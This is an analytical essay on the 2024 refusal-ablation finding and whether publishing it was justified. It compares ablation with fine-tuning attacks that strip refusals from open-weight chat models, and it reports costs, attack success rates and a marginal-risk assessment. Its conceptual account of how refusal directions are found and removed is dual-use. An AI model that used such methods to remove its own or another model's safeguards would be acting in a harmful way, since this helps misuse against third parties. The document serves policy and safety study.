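# Publishing a Training-Free Way to Remove Refusals from Open Models: The Case For and Against

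## What was found, and the terms the dispute uses

Refusal ablation edits an AI chat model so that it stops declining harmful requests. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) made the method public on 27 April 2024 in *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers discuss their work. They had set out to learn how chat models come to refuse, and what they learned also gave them a cheap way to switch refusals off. The finding was dual-use, meaning that it helps both the people who protect a system and the people who attack it, so they had to decide what to do with it.

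The researchers published the method mainly on the grounds that others could already remove the same safeguard in other ways. In the post, they themselves questioned whether publishing a new way to jailbreak open models had left the world better off on balance. Jailbreaking a model means getting it to answer requests that its developers trained it to refuse.

### Open weights, chat models and refusals

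A language model consists mostly of numbers, called parameters or weights, that it uses to predict what comes next in a piece of text. The models in this case had between 1.8 billion and 72 billion weights. A company can keep the weights on its own servers and let customers send in questions, as OpenAI does with the models behind ChatGPT. If it instead publishes the weights for anyone to download, run and alter, the model is called open-weight.

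A company that runs its own model can filter what comes in and goes out, watch for abuse and close accounts. Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, the developer can do none of this, and only the safeguards inside the weights remain. Such models cannot be contained after release, according to Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary*, and others can retrain them to get around their safeguards. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 also found misuse of open-weight models harder to prevent and trace, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* (2026).

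Developers build a chat model in two stages. They first train a network on a very large body of text until it predicts the next word well. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and has not been trained to decline requests. The second stage is fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model on a much smaller set of new examples. Fine-tuning teaches the model to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Refusal training is the part of fine-tuning that teaches the model to decline harmful requests.

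Anyone with a model's weights can also fine-tune it, and training it on examples of harmful requests paired with compliant answers can undo its refusals. Researchers had shown this in 2023, and the paper's argument for publishing relies heavily on it.

The finding came from interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. A model's weights are several billion numbers that nobody wrote by hand, and they explain very little on their own, so interpretability researchers study what the model computes as it runs. As a chat model processes a request, it keeps a list of thousands of numbers for each fragment of text, called the residual stream. Each layer of the network takes that list as input and adds to its numbers. A list of numbers can also represent an arrow in a space with one dimension per number, so researchers speak of directions in the residual stream. Several groups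 had shown before 2024 that a concept often corresponds to one such direction, so a researcher can push a model towards the concept or away from it by adding or subtracting along that direction.

### The refusal direction

Refusal turned out to work this way too. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues tested 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), the paper that followed the forum post. In each model they found a single direction, the refusal direction. Removing it from the model's internal activity made the model stop refusing most harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

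To see what removing a direction means, suppose that a model's internal state had two numbers instead of thousands, and that the first represented refusal and the second represented the topic of the request. A harmful request puts the model in the state (3, 4). Removing the refusal direction sets the first number to zero, which leaves (0, 4). The model still has its information about the topic, but nothing pushes it to refuse, so it answers. If a harmless request puts the model in the state (0, 5), adding 3 to the first number changes the state to (3, 5), and the model refuses.

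In a real model, the refusal direction involves all the numbers in the list rather than just one, so the subtraction changes each one a little. The arithmetic is otherwise the same. One measures how far the state extends along the refusal direction, then subtracts that amount along it.

None of this involves training, in which an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to bring the model's answers closer to a set of examples. To fine-tune refusals away, an attacker needs computing time and such examples, including harmful answers for the model to imitate. Arditi and colleagues needed neither, because they found the direction by comparing the model's average activity on harmful requests with its average on harmless ones, which only requires running the model, and then removed it by subtraction. They also showed that a single edit to the weights has the same effect as subtracting the direction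 while the model runs. Strictly speaking, "refusal ablation" means this edit. The edited model cannot represent the refusal direction at all, and it can be shared like any other model file. They report "minimal effect on other capabilities".

The April post tested the removal on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set whose ten categories include disinformation, hacking and physical harm. It scored each answer on whether it contained stock refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry", and on whether Llama Guard 2, a classifier from Meta, labelled it safe or unsafe. Refusals fell and unsafe answers rose across model families and sizes.

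The second score is needed because a model can leave out the apology and still write nothing harmful. But neither score measures whether an answer would help anyone do damage, since a classifier can mark both accurate instructions and vague, useless ones as unsafe. The same limitation applies to the usual measure in this literature, the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful test requests that a model answers after an attack.

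The reverse test added the direction on 128 harmless requests. Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, then declined to list five books on machine learning because doing so "would be unethical and potentially harmful". The authors picked that example for fun and thought the result unsurprising given earlier work. If only removing the direction had changed the model's behaviour, the edit might simply have damaged something. Since adding it also produces refusals, the direction looks like a cause of refusal and not merely something that accompanies it.

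The researchers acknowledged that they did not know how a model gets from the words of a request to the refusal direction, or from that direction to the words of a refusal. They said the direction might actually represent "harm" or "danger", and they were unsure whether later models that were larger or fine-tuned differently would behave the same way.

*Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, summarises two 2025 results that complicate the claim that a single direction controls refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues found whole families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the tendency to refuse it, so a jailbroken model may still represent a request as harmful while answering it.

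In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) studied refusals of dangerous requests alongside refusals of other kinds, such as when a question is too vague, asks for something the model cannot do, or treats the model as a person with a body. They computed a separate direction for each of 11 sets of prompts. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle, most pairs in one model scored between 0.4 and 0.6. Yet pushing a model along any of these directions had a similar effect. The model refused more requests, both harmful and harmless, as if every direction turned one shared knob, and the directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced. The effects of removal were less uniform, because removing the direction derived from safety refusals made those refusals collapse while the model still refused roughly 30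 to 50 per cent of the vague or impossible requests.

*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026), the newest work, supports the same conclusion in Gemma-2-9B-IT, another Google model. It separates refusals of harmful content from refusals to discuss the model's own instructions, and finds that the directions for the two are about 75 degrees apart.

The claim that refusal is one thing inside a model has not held up well as a full account. The practical claim, that removing one direction reduces refusals, has held up better. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) includes a replication in which removing the direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 68 to 20 per cent, with no refusals of harmless requests before or after. The practical claim is the one that matters in deciding whether to publish, because an attacker doesn't need a correct theory of refusal.

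### How a search for a circuit produced an attack

The project began as an attempt to find the circuit behind refusal, not to build a jailbreak. In interpretability, a circuit is a set of components inside a network that together carry out a recognisable task. The work started in the Supervised Program for Alignment Research at Berkeley, which pairs newcomers with mentors. Andy Arditi posted the first results as *Refusal mechanisms* on 8 December 2023, under the forum name andyrdt.

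The experiments used one model, the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's Llama 2, and two sets of 16 requests that differed only in the object the user wanted to make. Some objects were dangerous and others, such as pies and teddy bears, were harmless. The researchers copied internal activity from a run on a dangerous request into a run on a harmless one and looked for the places where this made the model refuse. Copying the activity of six small components was enough. When the researchers doubled the signal from these components, the model refused to explain how to make a pie and warned that a recipe might "promote unhealthy eating habits", so it clearly still had the information that the request was about a pie. The model seemed to represent topic and harmfulness separately, much like the two numbers in the toy case.

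The six components did not fully explain refusal, however. In reply to a reader's question, the researchers reported that the model still refused dangerous requests when the six were disabled, so it must have had other ways of producing refusals. But when they averaged the signal from the six and subtracted it, the model began to answer a request that it should have refused. An early form of the attack, on a single model, was therefore public more than four months before the April post.

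The work continued over the winter in the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS) programme under Neel Nanda, with Wes Gurnee as co-supervisor. According to *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, the team traced the rough outlines of a circuit but learned little from it. They suggest in a footnote that there may have been no distinct refusal circuit to find, because models acquire refusal only in fine-tuning, which seems to adjust existing mechanisms more than it builds new ones. The team turned from components to directions, and Arditi found that removing one of them bypassed refusals. Nanda later called this a "fallback idea" that Arditi had put together from partial results, and recalled that he hadn't thought the paper was a big deal at the time.

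This order of events is a problem for screening dual-use research at the outset. A reviewer of the original plan would have seen a study of how a safety behaviour works. The team found the attack partway through, when they already had results to write up.

The post of 27 April included a working demonstration. A day later, after a discussion in the comments about credit, Arditi and colleagues added a section separating what was new from what others had already established. They released the full paper, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, on 17 June 2024 and revised it on 15 July. It appeared that year in a workshop at ICML and in the main track of NeurIPS, two of the main machine-learning conferences. By then the abstract described the method as "simpler and more efficient than fine-tuning", which was a strength of the research but also a concern for anyone worried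 about misuse.

### The questions a publication decision has to answer

Someone in the authors' position, or someone judging them afterwards, has to work through these questions, roughly in this order:

1. What do the reasons for publishing assume, and is each assumption true?
2. What could people already do without the new method? That state of affairs is the baseline, and the risk that a release adds to it is the marginal risk.
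3. Who will take the method up, and how many of them would not have bothered with the older ones? Hobbyists soon adapted refusal ablation under the name "abliteration" to make uncensored models, meaning copies of open-weight models whose refusals someone has deliberately removed.
4. What do defenders gain from the finding, and did they in fact use it?
5. If "it is already possible" justifies one release, does it justify the next, given that each release makes more things possible?
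6. Which parts of the work should come out, when, and to whom?
7. What may a developer still claim about the safeguards of an open model? The answer turns on tamper resistance, which is how well a safeguard survives when someone alters the weights, and on tampering evaluations, in which testers alter a model as an attacker would and then measure what it will and can do.

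## The authors' argument for publishing, premise by premise

Arditi and colleagues defended their decision to publish in two short passages. One is the section on ethics near the end of the April post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*. They wrote the other for the paper that followed in June, *Refusal in Language Models* (2024). Neither passage sets the reasoning out in steps, but together they contain four premises:

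1. Fine-tuning already strips the safeguards from open chat models, and does so cheaply.
2. The developers of these chat models have also published the base models, which never had refusal training.
3. Today's models can do only limited harm, even without safeguards.
4. Showing how weak the safeguards are will inform decisions about releasing models and prompt people to build better safeguards.

The authors concluded from these premises that they should publish. In both April and June, they relied on the premises about fine-tuning and the value of exposing the weakness. They mentioned the base models only in April and the limited harm only in June.

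### How the wording changed

In the summary of the April post, the researchers wrote, "We do not believe this introduces any new risks". In the June paper they acknowledged that the method "marginally lowers the bar" for jailbreaking open models, and they put the computing cost of jailbreaking a 70-billion-parameter model at under $5. They still denied that the method would "substantially alter the risk profile of open sourcing models".

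The authors made this concession without presenting any new fact. In April they had already called their method "even simpler and cheaper" than the earlier ones and concluded that it added no risk. In June they drew a different conclusion from the same comparison. The June version is more defensible, because an easier attack adds some risk unless everyone who wanted to carry it out could already use the old one.

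The concession also means the authors need to weigh the scientific benefit of publishing against the added risk, however small. If publishing added no risk, even a slight benefit would be enough to justify it. The authors called the risk marginal and the benefit "crucial", but they did not compare the two.

They also changed what they were measuring. In April they denied that disclosing the method would introduce new risk, whereas in June they denied that it would much alter the risk of open-sourcing models, which is far larger. Suppose that open models contribute to 1,000 frauds a year and that a new method adds 20. That raises the risk of open-sourcing by only 2 per cent, which few people would call substantial, but someone deciding whether to publish the method is responsible for the 20 extra frauds.

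The researchers revised *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* as late as 30 October 2024 and kept the wording of the ethics paragraph, so they settled on the position they took in June.

### Whether the premises hold

The premise about fine-tuning has the best support. The authors cite 2023 work by Lermen, Yang, Zhan and their respective colleagues, who all removed safeguards by fine-tuning. They present it as an advantage that ablation requires no harmful answers to train on, but they note in the June paper that fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken safeguards, which reduces that advantage.

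The argument also depends on the older method leaving an attacker with an equally useful model. If fine-tuning damaged the model and ablation did not, ablation would offer something new even if both removed refusals completely. The paper has some evidence on this. The largest Llama 3 model scored 79.9 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, before ablation and 79.8 after. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell by 1 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each of five families. Yang and colleagues had also found lower TruthfulQA scores after fine-tuning, so the two methods share at least this side effect.

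That is a thin basis for treating the two methods as equivalent, and later researchers were slow to add to it. As late as April 2026, Halloran observed in *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* that most studies had measured refusal rates for one removal method at a time. The methods' relative effects on what a model could do for an attacker were still unknown. Halloran was comparing ablation with jailbreak-tuning, a form of fine-tuning that removes safeguards. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues therefore had good grounds for believing that both methods stop refusals, but much weaker grounds for believing that both produce the same model.

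The premise about base models is true of the models the authors tested, but it supports their conclusion less than it first appears to. A base model only continues text, so an attacker has to fine-tune it to get a helpful assistant, whereas an ablated chat model already is one. The premise therefore adds little to the argument beyond a second way to use fine-tuning, which the authors had already covered.

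The premise also applies only to the chat models "we consider here", in the words of the April post, but anyone can try a published method on later models. If a developer released a chat model and kept its base model private, the premise would fail for that model. The authors gave no reason for leaving the premise out in June.

They cite two sources for the claim that current models can do little harm. One is Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, which sets out how the AI company plans to match its precautions to its models' abilities. The other is a study by Mouton and colleagues on biological attacks. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) cites the same study for the finding that language models did not significantly increase access to the information needed for such attacks, compared with the internet.

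This evidence concerns catastrophic misuse, and a low risk of catastrophe is a good reason to worry less about publishing. But the evidence has little bearing on fraud or harassment, which take no rare expertise. In one example from the April post, Gemma 7B drafted a phishing email after the researchers removed its refusal direction.

The premise also has a time limit. The authors wrote in the same sentence that the risk "could become significant in the near future". A published method stays available for later models, and if it works equally well on a more dangerous one two years later, the harmlessness of the 2024 models will not have protected anyone. The premise therefore supports publishing only with a further assumption, such as that developers will have replaced the fragile safeguards by then. The authors hoped for this in April, when they wrote that the work might motivate more robust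 safety fine-tuning.

That hope is part of the premise about benefits, which is hard to reconcile with the premise about fine-tuning. If people already knew that anyone could strip an open model's safeguards cheaply, those deciding whether to release models had the most important fact and would learn little from one more demonstration. If they did not know it, the weakness was less familiar than the authors supposed, and some potential attackers may not have known it either.

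There are two ways to reconcile the premises. Specialists and determined attackers may have known about fine-tuning while policymakers did not. This is plausible, but the authors do not argue for it, and a technical paper would then have to reach policymakers to do its good. Or the new result may have been news even to specialists. The fine-tuning studies showed that more training can undo refusals. The ablation study showed that refusals depend on one direction in the model's activity, which helps to explain why they are so fragile and gives developers something specific to protect. In April the authors described their contribution as "an additional data point" on the brittleness of safety fine-tuning. The benefit of publishing, like the risk, therefore has to be measured as an addition to what people already had.

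### The six steps of a marginal-risk assessment

In February 2024, two months before the April post, Kapoor and colleagues published a method for assessing the marginal risk of misuse from openly releasing foundation models, which are large models that people adapt to many uses. They define marginal risk as the additional risk to society relative to existing technologies, closed models or some other reference point, so a marginal risk can be very large. Arditi and colleagues meant "slightly" when they wrote that their method "marginally" lowers the bar. A marginal-risk assessment could find that the added risk is slight, but the claim needs such an assessment to support it.

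The framework borrows from threat modelling in computer security, in which analysts work out who might attack a system, how, and with what resources. It has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including the kind of misuse, how it would happen and who would do it.
2. Establish how much of this misuse already happens, or could happen, without the release.
3. Describe the defences that already exist, both technical and legal.
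4. Gather evidence of what the release adds, given the existing risk and defences.
5. Ask how easily people could defend themselves against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Two examples from Kapoor and colleagues bear on the phrase "already possible". In both, an older way of doing the same harm existed, but they reached different conclusions about the marginal risk of open models. They judged the risk to be low for using AI to find weaknesses in software, because attackers have long had automated tools for this and defenders can use the new models too. They found a considerable marginal risk for making sexual images of real people without their consent, even though people could do this with Photoshop for years before open image models appeared, and simple face-swapping tools had been popular for a decade. Open models can be fine-tuned to depict a specific person,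 and once someone has shared such a model, non-experts find it much easier to use than Photoshop.

The framework is about releasing models, but its steps work equally well for releasing a method. The results of applying them to the April and June texts follow.

| Step | What Arditi and colleagues did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Referred to misuse in general, without naming a kind of misuse or attacker | Skipped |
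| Existing risk | Cited evidence that fine-tuning removes refusals and that current models pose a low risk | Carried out by citation |
| Existing defences | Considered only the model's own refusals, which they regarded as already broken | Assumed |
| Evidence of marginal risk | Measured how well the method works and what it costs, but not who would take it up | Half carried out, half assumed |
| Ease of defence | Hoped that others would build more robust safeguards | Skipped |
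| Uncertainty | Warned that the danger of misuse could grow, but expressed no doubt about uptake | Partly carried out |

Leaving out the threat matters most, because the other answers depend on it. A well-funded group planning a serious attack would hardly notice the difference in cost between fine-tuning and ablation. If that is the threat, the authors' conclusion is probably right. But for someone with one ordinary graphics card who wants to harass a classmate, having to assemble training data and run a training job might be enough of a nuisance to make them give up. Because the same method can add nothing to one threat and a good deal to another, readers need to know which threat a verdict on "risk" refers to.

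The authors may have weakened their own case by omitting other defences. Kapoor and colleagues point out that email filters can catch phishing messages whether a person or a machine wrote them, so an uncensored model does not get its user past the filters. Laws against fraud also still apply. If the authors had counted these protections, they could have argued that losing a model's refusals matters less than it seems, at least for some crimes. They would also have had to consider the websites that host modified models. Kapoor and colleagues thought it feasible to crack down on the distribution of image models tailored to abuse, even though nobody could contain the general-purpose models behind them. How far a removal method spreads depends partly on whether something similar could work for uncensored chat models.

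The authors tested the technical side of the fourth step extensively. In the June paper, they ran ablated models on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set for comparing jailbreaks. The largest Qwen model answered 78 per cent of them. The largest Llama 2 model answered only 4.4 per cent with its default system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), but 62.9 per cent without it. Anyone who runs an open model at home can leave the prompt out, so the higher figure is the relevant one.

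The rival methods in that comparison all change the text that the model receives. The comparison omits fine-tuning, although fine-tuning is the baseline in the ethical argument. The ethics paragraph gives the $5 figure for ablation but none for fine-tuning, so readers cannot tell from it how much ablation lowers the barrier to removing refusals.

Defence is particularly difficult for open models, because a developer cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. Even if the paper led someone to invent a perfect safeguard, it would protect only future models, and the 13 that the authors tested would remain as easy to edit as before. A software company can often fix a reported flaw and send the fix to its users, but the developer of an open model cannot make anyone replace an old copy.

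It would be unfair to hold a few sentences in an interpretability paper to the standard of a full risk assessment. Even among seven studies that were about misuse, Kapoor and colleagues found six incomplete under their framework. They stressed that an incomplete analysis is not necessarily wrong, but that it cannot show on its own that open models have increased the risk. Those studies warned of danger, but the same limit applies to an incomplete argument that a method adds little risk. Arditi and colleagues may have been right that their method made no substantial difference, but what they wrote does not establish it.

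Even completing all six steps would not have told them whether to publish. Kapoor and colleagues say their framework does not weigh benefits against risks or count what society loses when something stays unreleased. It also covers only known risks. An author who found a small marginal risk would still have to decide whether the scientific gain justified that risk.

### How a method can be a real advance and a negligible danger

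In the body of the June paper, the authors recommend their method as "a simpler way to jailbreak open-source models". It needs no training and no examples of harmful answers. In the ethics paragraph, they list the same two advantages but play down their consequences. In the conference abstract, they add that the method is more efficient than fine-tuning. A sceptical reader could say that the authors present the improvement as large when describing the research but small when describing the risk.

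The authors' account of earlier work adds to the suspicion. In the related work section of the April post, they write that Rimsky and colleagues tried pushing a model away from refusal but found that this did not bypass refusals in free-form answers. Zou and colleagues had made a model refuse more by adding a direction but, according to the authors, had reported no results on bypassing refusal. So the authors regarded removing refusals without training as their own contribution, while their ethical argument depended on others having achieved the same outcome by training.

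Both claims can be true. Suppose that removing refusals by fine-tuning costs a person the equivalent of $200 in money, time and learning, and that ablation costs $20. These figures are invented, and the effort would differ from one person to another. A criminal group willing to spend $5,000 would have removed the refusals anyway. A bored teenager willing to spend $5 still won't do it. The new method changes what happens only for people whose limit lies between $20 and $200. If there are N such people and each does an average amount of harm h with the model, then the added harm is roughly:

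added harm = N × h

The method is ten times cheaper regardless of N and h. If hardly anyone has a limit in that range, or if the people in it mostly want a model that will write gruesome fiction, the added harm is close to zero and the authors are right on both counts. If many people are in that range and some of them mean to do damage, the same method adds a serious risk. The formula leaves out people who would have fine-tuned one model and now edit ten, so it underestimates the added harm if those extra models do harm.

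One person can remove a model's refusals and upload the result for everyone else to download. Nanda later recalled thinking along these lines, that "you only need one person who actually cares". If finished copies are already available, the cost of making one hardly matters to most users, and N may be small even when demand is high. A cheaper method would still affect supply, because more people could make copies, they could do so sooner after a model's release, and they might bother with models too obscure to justify a training run. The reasoning also assumes that before April 2024 people were sharing uncensored copies of the models that others wanted. The authors offered no evidence of this in either ethical passage.

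The method could also be a scientific advance without being much of a danger. The researchers wanted to test whether they understood a model's internals correctly, and they wrote in the April post that the jailbreak "validates our interpretability results". The edit only has to work to serve as that test, even if it is less efficient than fine-tuning. The authors could therefore have claimed the full scientific result without recommending the method for its convenience. By calling it simpler and more efficient, they made a second claim, about how attractive it would be to use.

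Much of the dispute comes from treating "no new ability" and "no new users" as the same claim. The first claim means that someone could already turn a chat model into one that answers harmful requests equally well. A single demonstration of fine-tuning nearly proves this, and the authors could cite several. The second means that the same people would remove refusals whether or not the method was published. Demonstrations can't prove this, because it depends on how many people fine-tuning had put off. Finding out would require asking people who use open models, or looking at how many of them were already removing refusals and what stopped the rest.

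In April the authors denied any new risk. That denial depends on both claims, but they had evidence only for the one about ability. Their June statement that the method "marginally lowers the bar" is a forecast about users, and they gave no estimate for it. Nanda later conceded in a comment on the April post that he had misjudged the demand.

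## Comparing the new method with what was already possible

The baseline for the April post is what someone with an open chat model could do on 26 April 2024, the day before it appeared. That person could fine-tune the refusals away, download a copy somebody else had fine-tuned, or choose a model released with little or no refusal training. By then researchers had measured fine-tuning closely but had hardly looked at the other two options.

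### What fine-tuning could already do

Most of the measurements date from October and November 2023, a few months after Meta released Llama 2. *Llama 2* (2023) describes the several kinds of safety training Meta gave the chat versions. Several research groups set out to undo that training at almost the same time.

In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained eight chat models from five organisations, including two sizes of Llama 2, to answer harmful questions. Each model was trained on 100 questions with answers, which took no more than an hour on a GPU. Before the training, the models gave harmful answers to between 0 and 25.5 per cent of 200 test questions. Afterwards, they did so for 98 to 99.5 per cent. The test questions came from categories left out of the training examples, so the models had not merely learned to answer particular questions. By the researchers' count,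 Meta had used about 100,000 examples to make Llama 2 safe, a thousand times as many as the attack needed to undo that work.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, used even fewer examples. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on 10 harmful examples and had GPT-4 rate its answers to 330 harmful requests on a scale of harm from 1 to 5. The share rated 5 rose from 0.3 to 50 per cent, and to 80 per cent with 50 examples. In another test, training on ten examples with no harmful content raised the share from zero to as much as 72 per cent. Even a popular set of ordinary instructions, of the kind used to make models more helpful, raised it to 16 per cent.

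Larger models were no safer. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, fine-tuned the largest Llama 2 on one GPU for less than $200, including the cost of generating the training examples. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests, and the fine-tuned model refused 5. Its scores on two general tests each rose by about a point. Gade, Lermen and colleagues (2023), in *BadLlama*, did the same to the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on the same budget, and wrote in the abstract that safety fine-tuning is "ineffective at preventing misuse" once a developer has released the weights.

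Arditi and colleagues also cite *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2023). Fine-tuning on 340 examples, for less than $245, raised the share of 59 forbidden requests that GPT-4 answered harmfully from 6.8 to 94.9 per cent. But GPT-4 is a closed model, so customers send training examples to OpenAI, which runs the training and can reject examples. OpenAI began to filter some harmful ones after Zhan and colleagues reported their result. The same kind of filter blocked the harmful training sets in *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (2023), but it let harmless ones through, and these were enough to raise GPT-4's average harm score from 1.07 to 4.6 out of 5. Both results support the general point that safety training is easy to undo. They are weaker evidence about the baseline for open models, where an attacker has no filter to get past.

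These attacks can't be reliably ranked by their success rates, because the studies measured success differently. Lermen and colleagues mostly counted stock refusal phrases, Qi and colleagues counted only answers to which GPT-4 gave the highest harmfulness score, and Zhan and colleagues asked an expert whether the answer contained useful information. A model that scored 99 per cent on one of these measures might well score 80 on another. In all the studies, however, a small amount of training removed most refusals, and those that also ran general tests found little change in the model's other abilities.

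In January 2024, Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, also presented the finding to non-specialists in a policy brief, *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning*. That makes it harder to defend the April post on the grounds that policymakers had no way of knowing about fine-tuning, although the brief's publication doesn't prove that anyone in government read it.

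### Models that needed no attack

Zhan and colleagues used an existing uncensored version of the largest Llama 2 model to generate the harmful answers they trained GPT-4 on. In their cost estimate, they treat it as a model that customers can run by the hour through Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. So by November 2023, a person who had never trained a model could already use an uncensored copy from the leading open family. Arditi and colleagues could have cited this to support their assumption that such copies were in circulation. But one example doesn't show how many others there were or how quickly they followed each new release.

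Volkov (2024), in *Badllama 3*, adds that most open-weight models never had safety fine-tuning at all, and that the few that did "get freely available jailbreaks in days". His example is a good uncensored copy of Llama 3 70B that appeared 20 days after the original. That copy was made with ablation, the new method, which was posted nine days after Meta released Llama 3 on 18 April 2024. The example therefore shows how fast people took up ablation, but it doesn't show whether they needed it, because we don't know how long they would have taken with fine-tuning.

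Someone who wanted only an occasional answer did not have to alter a model either. When Lermen and colleagues made a simple change to the prompt, the unmodified Llama 2 models went from refusing nearly all requests to refusing between 35 and 55 per cent. A patient user could therefore get many answers by rephrasing requests, while fine-tuning and ablation are for people who want the model to answer every time.

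### Both methods on the same model

The 2023 studies could not compare fine-tuning with ablation because nobody had published ablation yet. Volkov, a researcher at Palisade Research, compared them in July 2024 on two sizes of Llama 3. His study is an early exception to Halloran's complaint that studies of this kind look at one removal method at a time.

The table gives averages from his results for standard fine-tuning and for ablation. For each model, the first row covers six HarmBench categories of harmful request, excluding copyright, which the benchmark scores differently. The second row covers six general tests of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness, and the third shows only the school mathematics test from those six.

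| | Original | Fine-tuned | Ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B: harmful requests answered (%) | 10.2 | 92.9 | 93.0 |
| Llama 3 8B: general tests (%) | 66.2 | 64.6 | 64.6 |
| Llama 3 8B: mathematics (%) | 76.0 | 67.6 | 71.4 |
| Llama 3 70B: harmful requests answered (%) | 18.2 | 96.4 | 92.3 |
| Llama 3 70B: general tests (%) | 76.6 | 75.9 | 76.4 |
| Llama 3 70B: mathematics (%) | 91.6 | 87.0 | 92.5 |

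On the smaller model, the two methods performed almost equally. On the larger one, fine-tuning removed slightly more refusals than ablation but did slightly more damage. The gap in refusals comes mainly from harassment, where the fine-tuned model answered every request and the ablated one answered 80 per cent.

Volkov used shortened versions of the general tests, so differences of a few points may be noise. Arditi and colleagues sent him their ablated models, so he compared the work of an experienced fine-tuner with that of the people who invented ablation. A hobbyist might do worse with either method, and we can't tell from the table which one. As usual, the success rates don't measure the quality of the harmful answers. The answers looked reasonable to Volkov, but he left a proper comparison of their quality for a later version.

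Even so, this evidence that the two methods produce roughly the same model is much better than what the authors had in April. It supports their claim that ablation gave people no new ability, at least for these two models.

### Money and time

Lermen and colleagues had spent up to $200 removing refusals from a 70-billion-parameter model, and Arditi and colleagues put the cost of ablating a model of that size at less than $5. Based on these two figures alone, removing refusals would seem to have become about forty times cheaper.

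The $200 included training data, while the $5 covered only computing. When Volkov priced only the computing, fine-tuning came to less than $2.50 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and less than 50 cents for the smaller one. These figures are upper limits, so they do not prove that fine-tuning is cheaper, but they do show that the new method could save less than $2.50 on computing for either model, which is too little to matter to most people.

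The cost of fine-tuning had also been falling for reasons unrelated to refusals. Volkov estimates that removing safety training from a model of about this ability took hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022, tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024, as people wrote better training software and models became more capable for their size. In a June 2024 summary of the project, Volkov says the cost had fallen from $200 for the first BadLlama to nothing, because the smaller Llama 3 fits on free hardware. All this would have happened without the April post. Ablation in the summer of 2024 should therefore be compared with fine-tuning at that summer's prices, and it saves almost no money.

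The new method saves some time. Standard fine-tuning took Volkov 5 minutes for the smaller Llama 3 model and 45 minutes for the larger one. He found that newer methods, including ablation, cut computing time by a factor of three to five, but his best time for the larger model is 30 minutes, a smaller gain. The saving is less than an hour, and a person does the job only once per model.

### Training data

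Most of the cost of fine-tuning was in preparing the data. Zhan and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning GPT-4 costs about $63, while writing the harmful requests, generating answers to them and removing the useless ones costs another $180. Fine-tuning the cheaper GPT-3.5 costs about $2, so nearly all of the cost is data. Volkov could fine-tune for so little because his team already had two private datasets of about 5,000 and 18,000 questions with answers.

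Ablation avoids this expense because it needs only requests, and researchers had already published plenty of them for testing safeguards. This advantage is real but not large, because two earlier papers had shown that data was not much of an obstacle to fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues had shown that 100 examples were enough. Qi and colleagues took theirs from a collection that Anthropic had already published, and also found that ten harmless examples could remove most refusals.

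People can also share fine-tuning data, so once someone posts a suitable dataset online, others do not have to assemble their own. Ablation was therefore most useful to people who wanted to work alone and did not know where to find such a dataset, or who did not want a file of harmful answers on their computer.

### Damage to the model, and refusals left behind

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (June 2024), Arditi and colleagues found that ablation usually changed knowledge and reasoning scores by about a point or less. Fine-tuning had preserved models' abilities about as well. Yang and colleagues found that the average score on six ability tests went from 47.2 to 47.3 for the smaller Llama 2 model and from 55.8 to 55.1 for the larger. One of the other models improved by more than two points. The only sign of a lasting difference is in Volkov's mathematics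 results, where fine-tuning lowered the two models' scores by 8 and 5 points, while ablation lowered the smaller model's score by 5 and left the larger model's unchanged.

Ablation was less thorough on some models. After ablation, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 answered 22.6 per cent of harmful HarmBench requests with its default system prompt and 79.9 per cent without it. The higher figure is below the 98.5 per cent that Yang and colleagues reached by fine-tuning the same model, and almost the same as the 80 per cent that Qi and colleagues reached. Because all three used different test questions and judges, these results show at most that ablation had no clear advantage.

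The two weaknesses would trouble different people. Someone who wants help with a long technical task would prefer a model with intact reasoning, even if it occasionally refuses, while someone who wants to automate abusive messages has little use for mathematics and would be annoyed by refusals. The difference is not large enough to make a useless model useful to either of them.

### Skill and convenience

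If both methods cost a few dollars and produce similar models, any advantage ablation has must lie in the data it doesn't need and in how easy it is to use. Nobody has measured ease of use, for example by timing beginners with each method.

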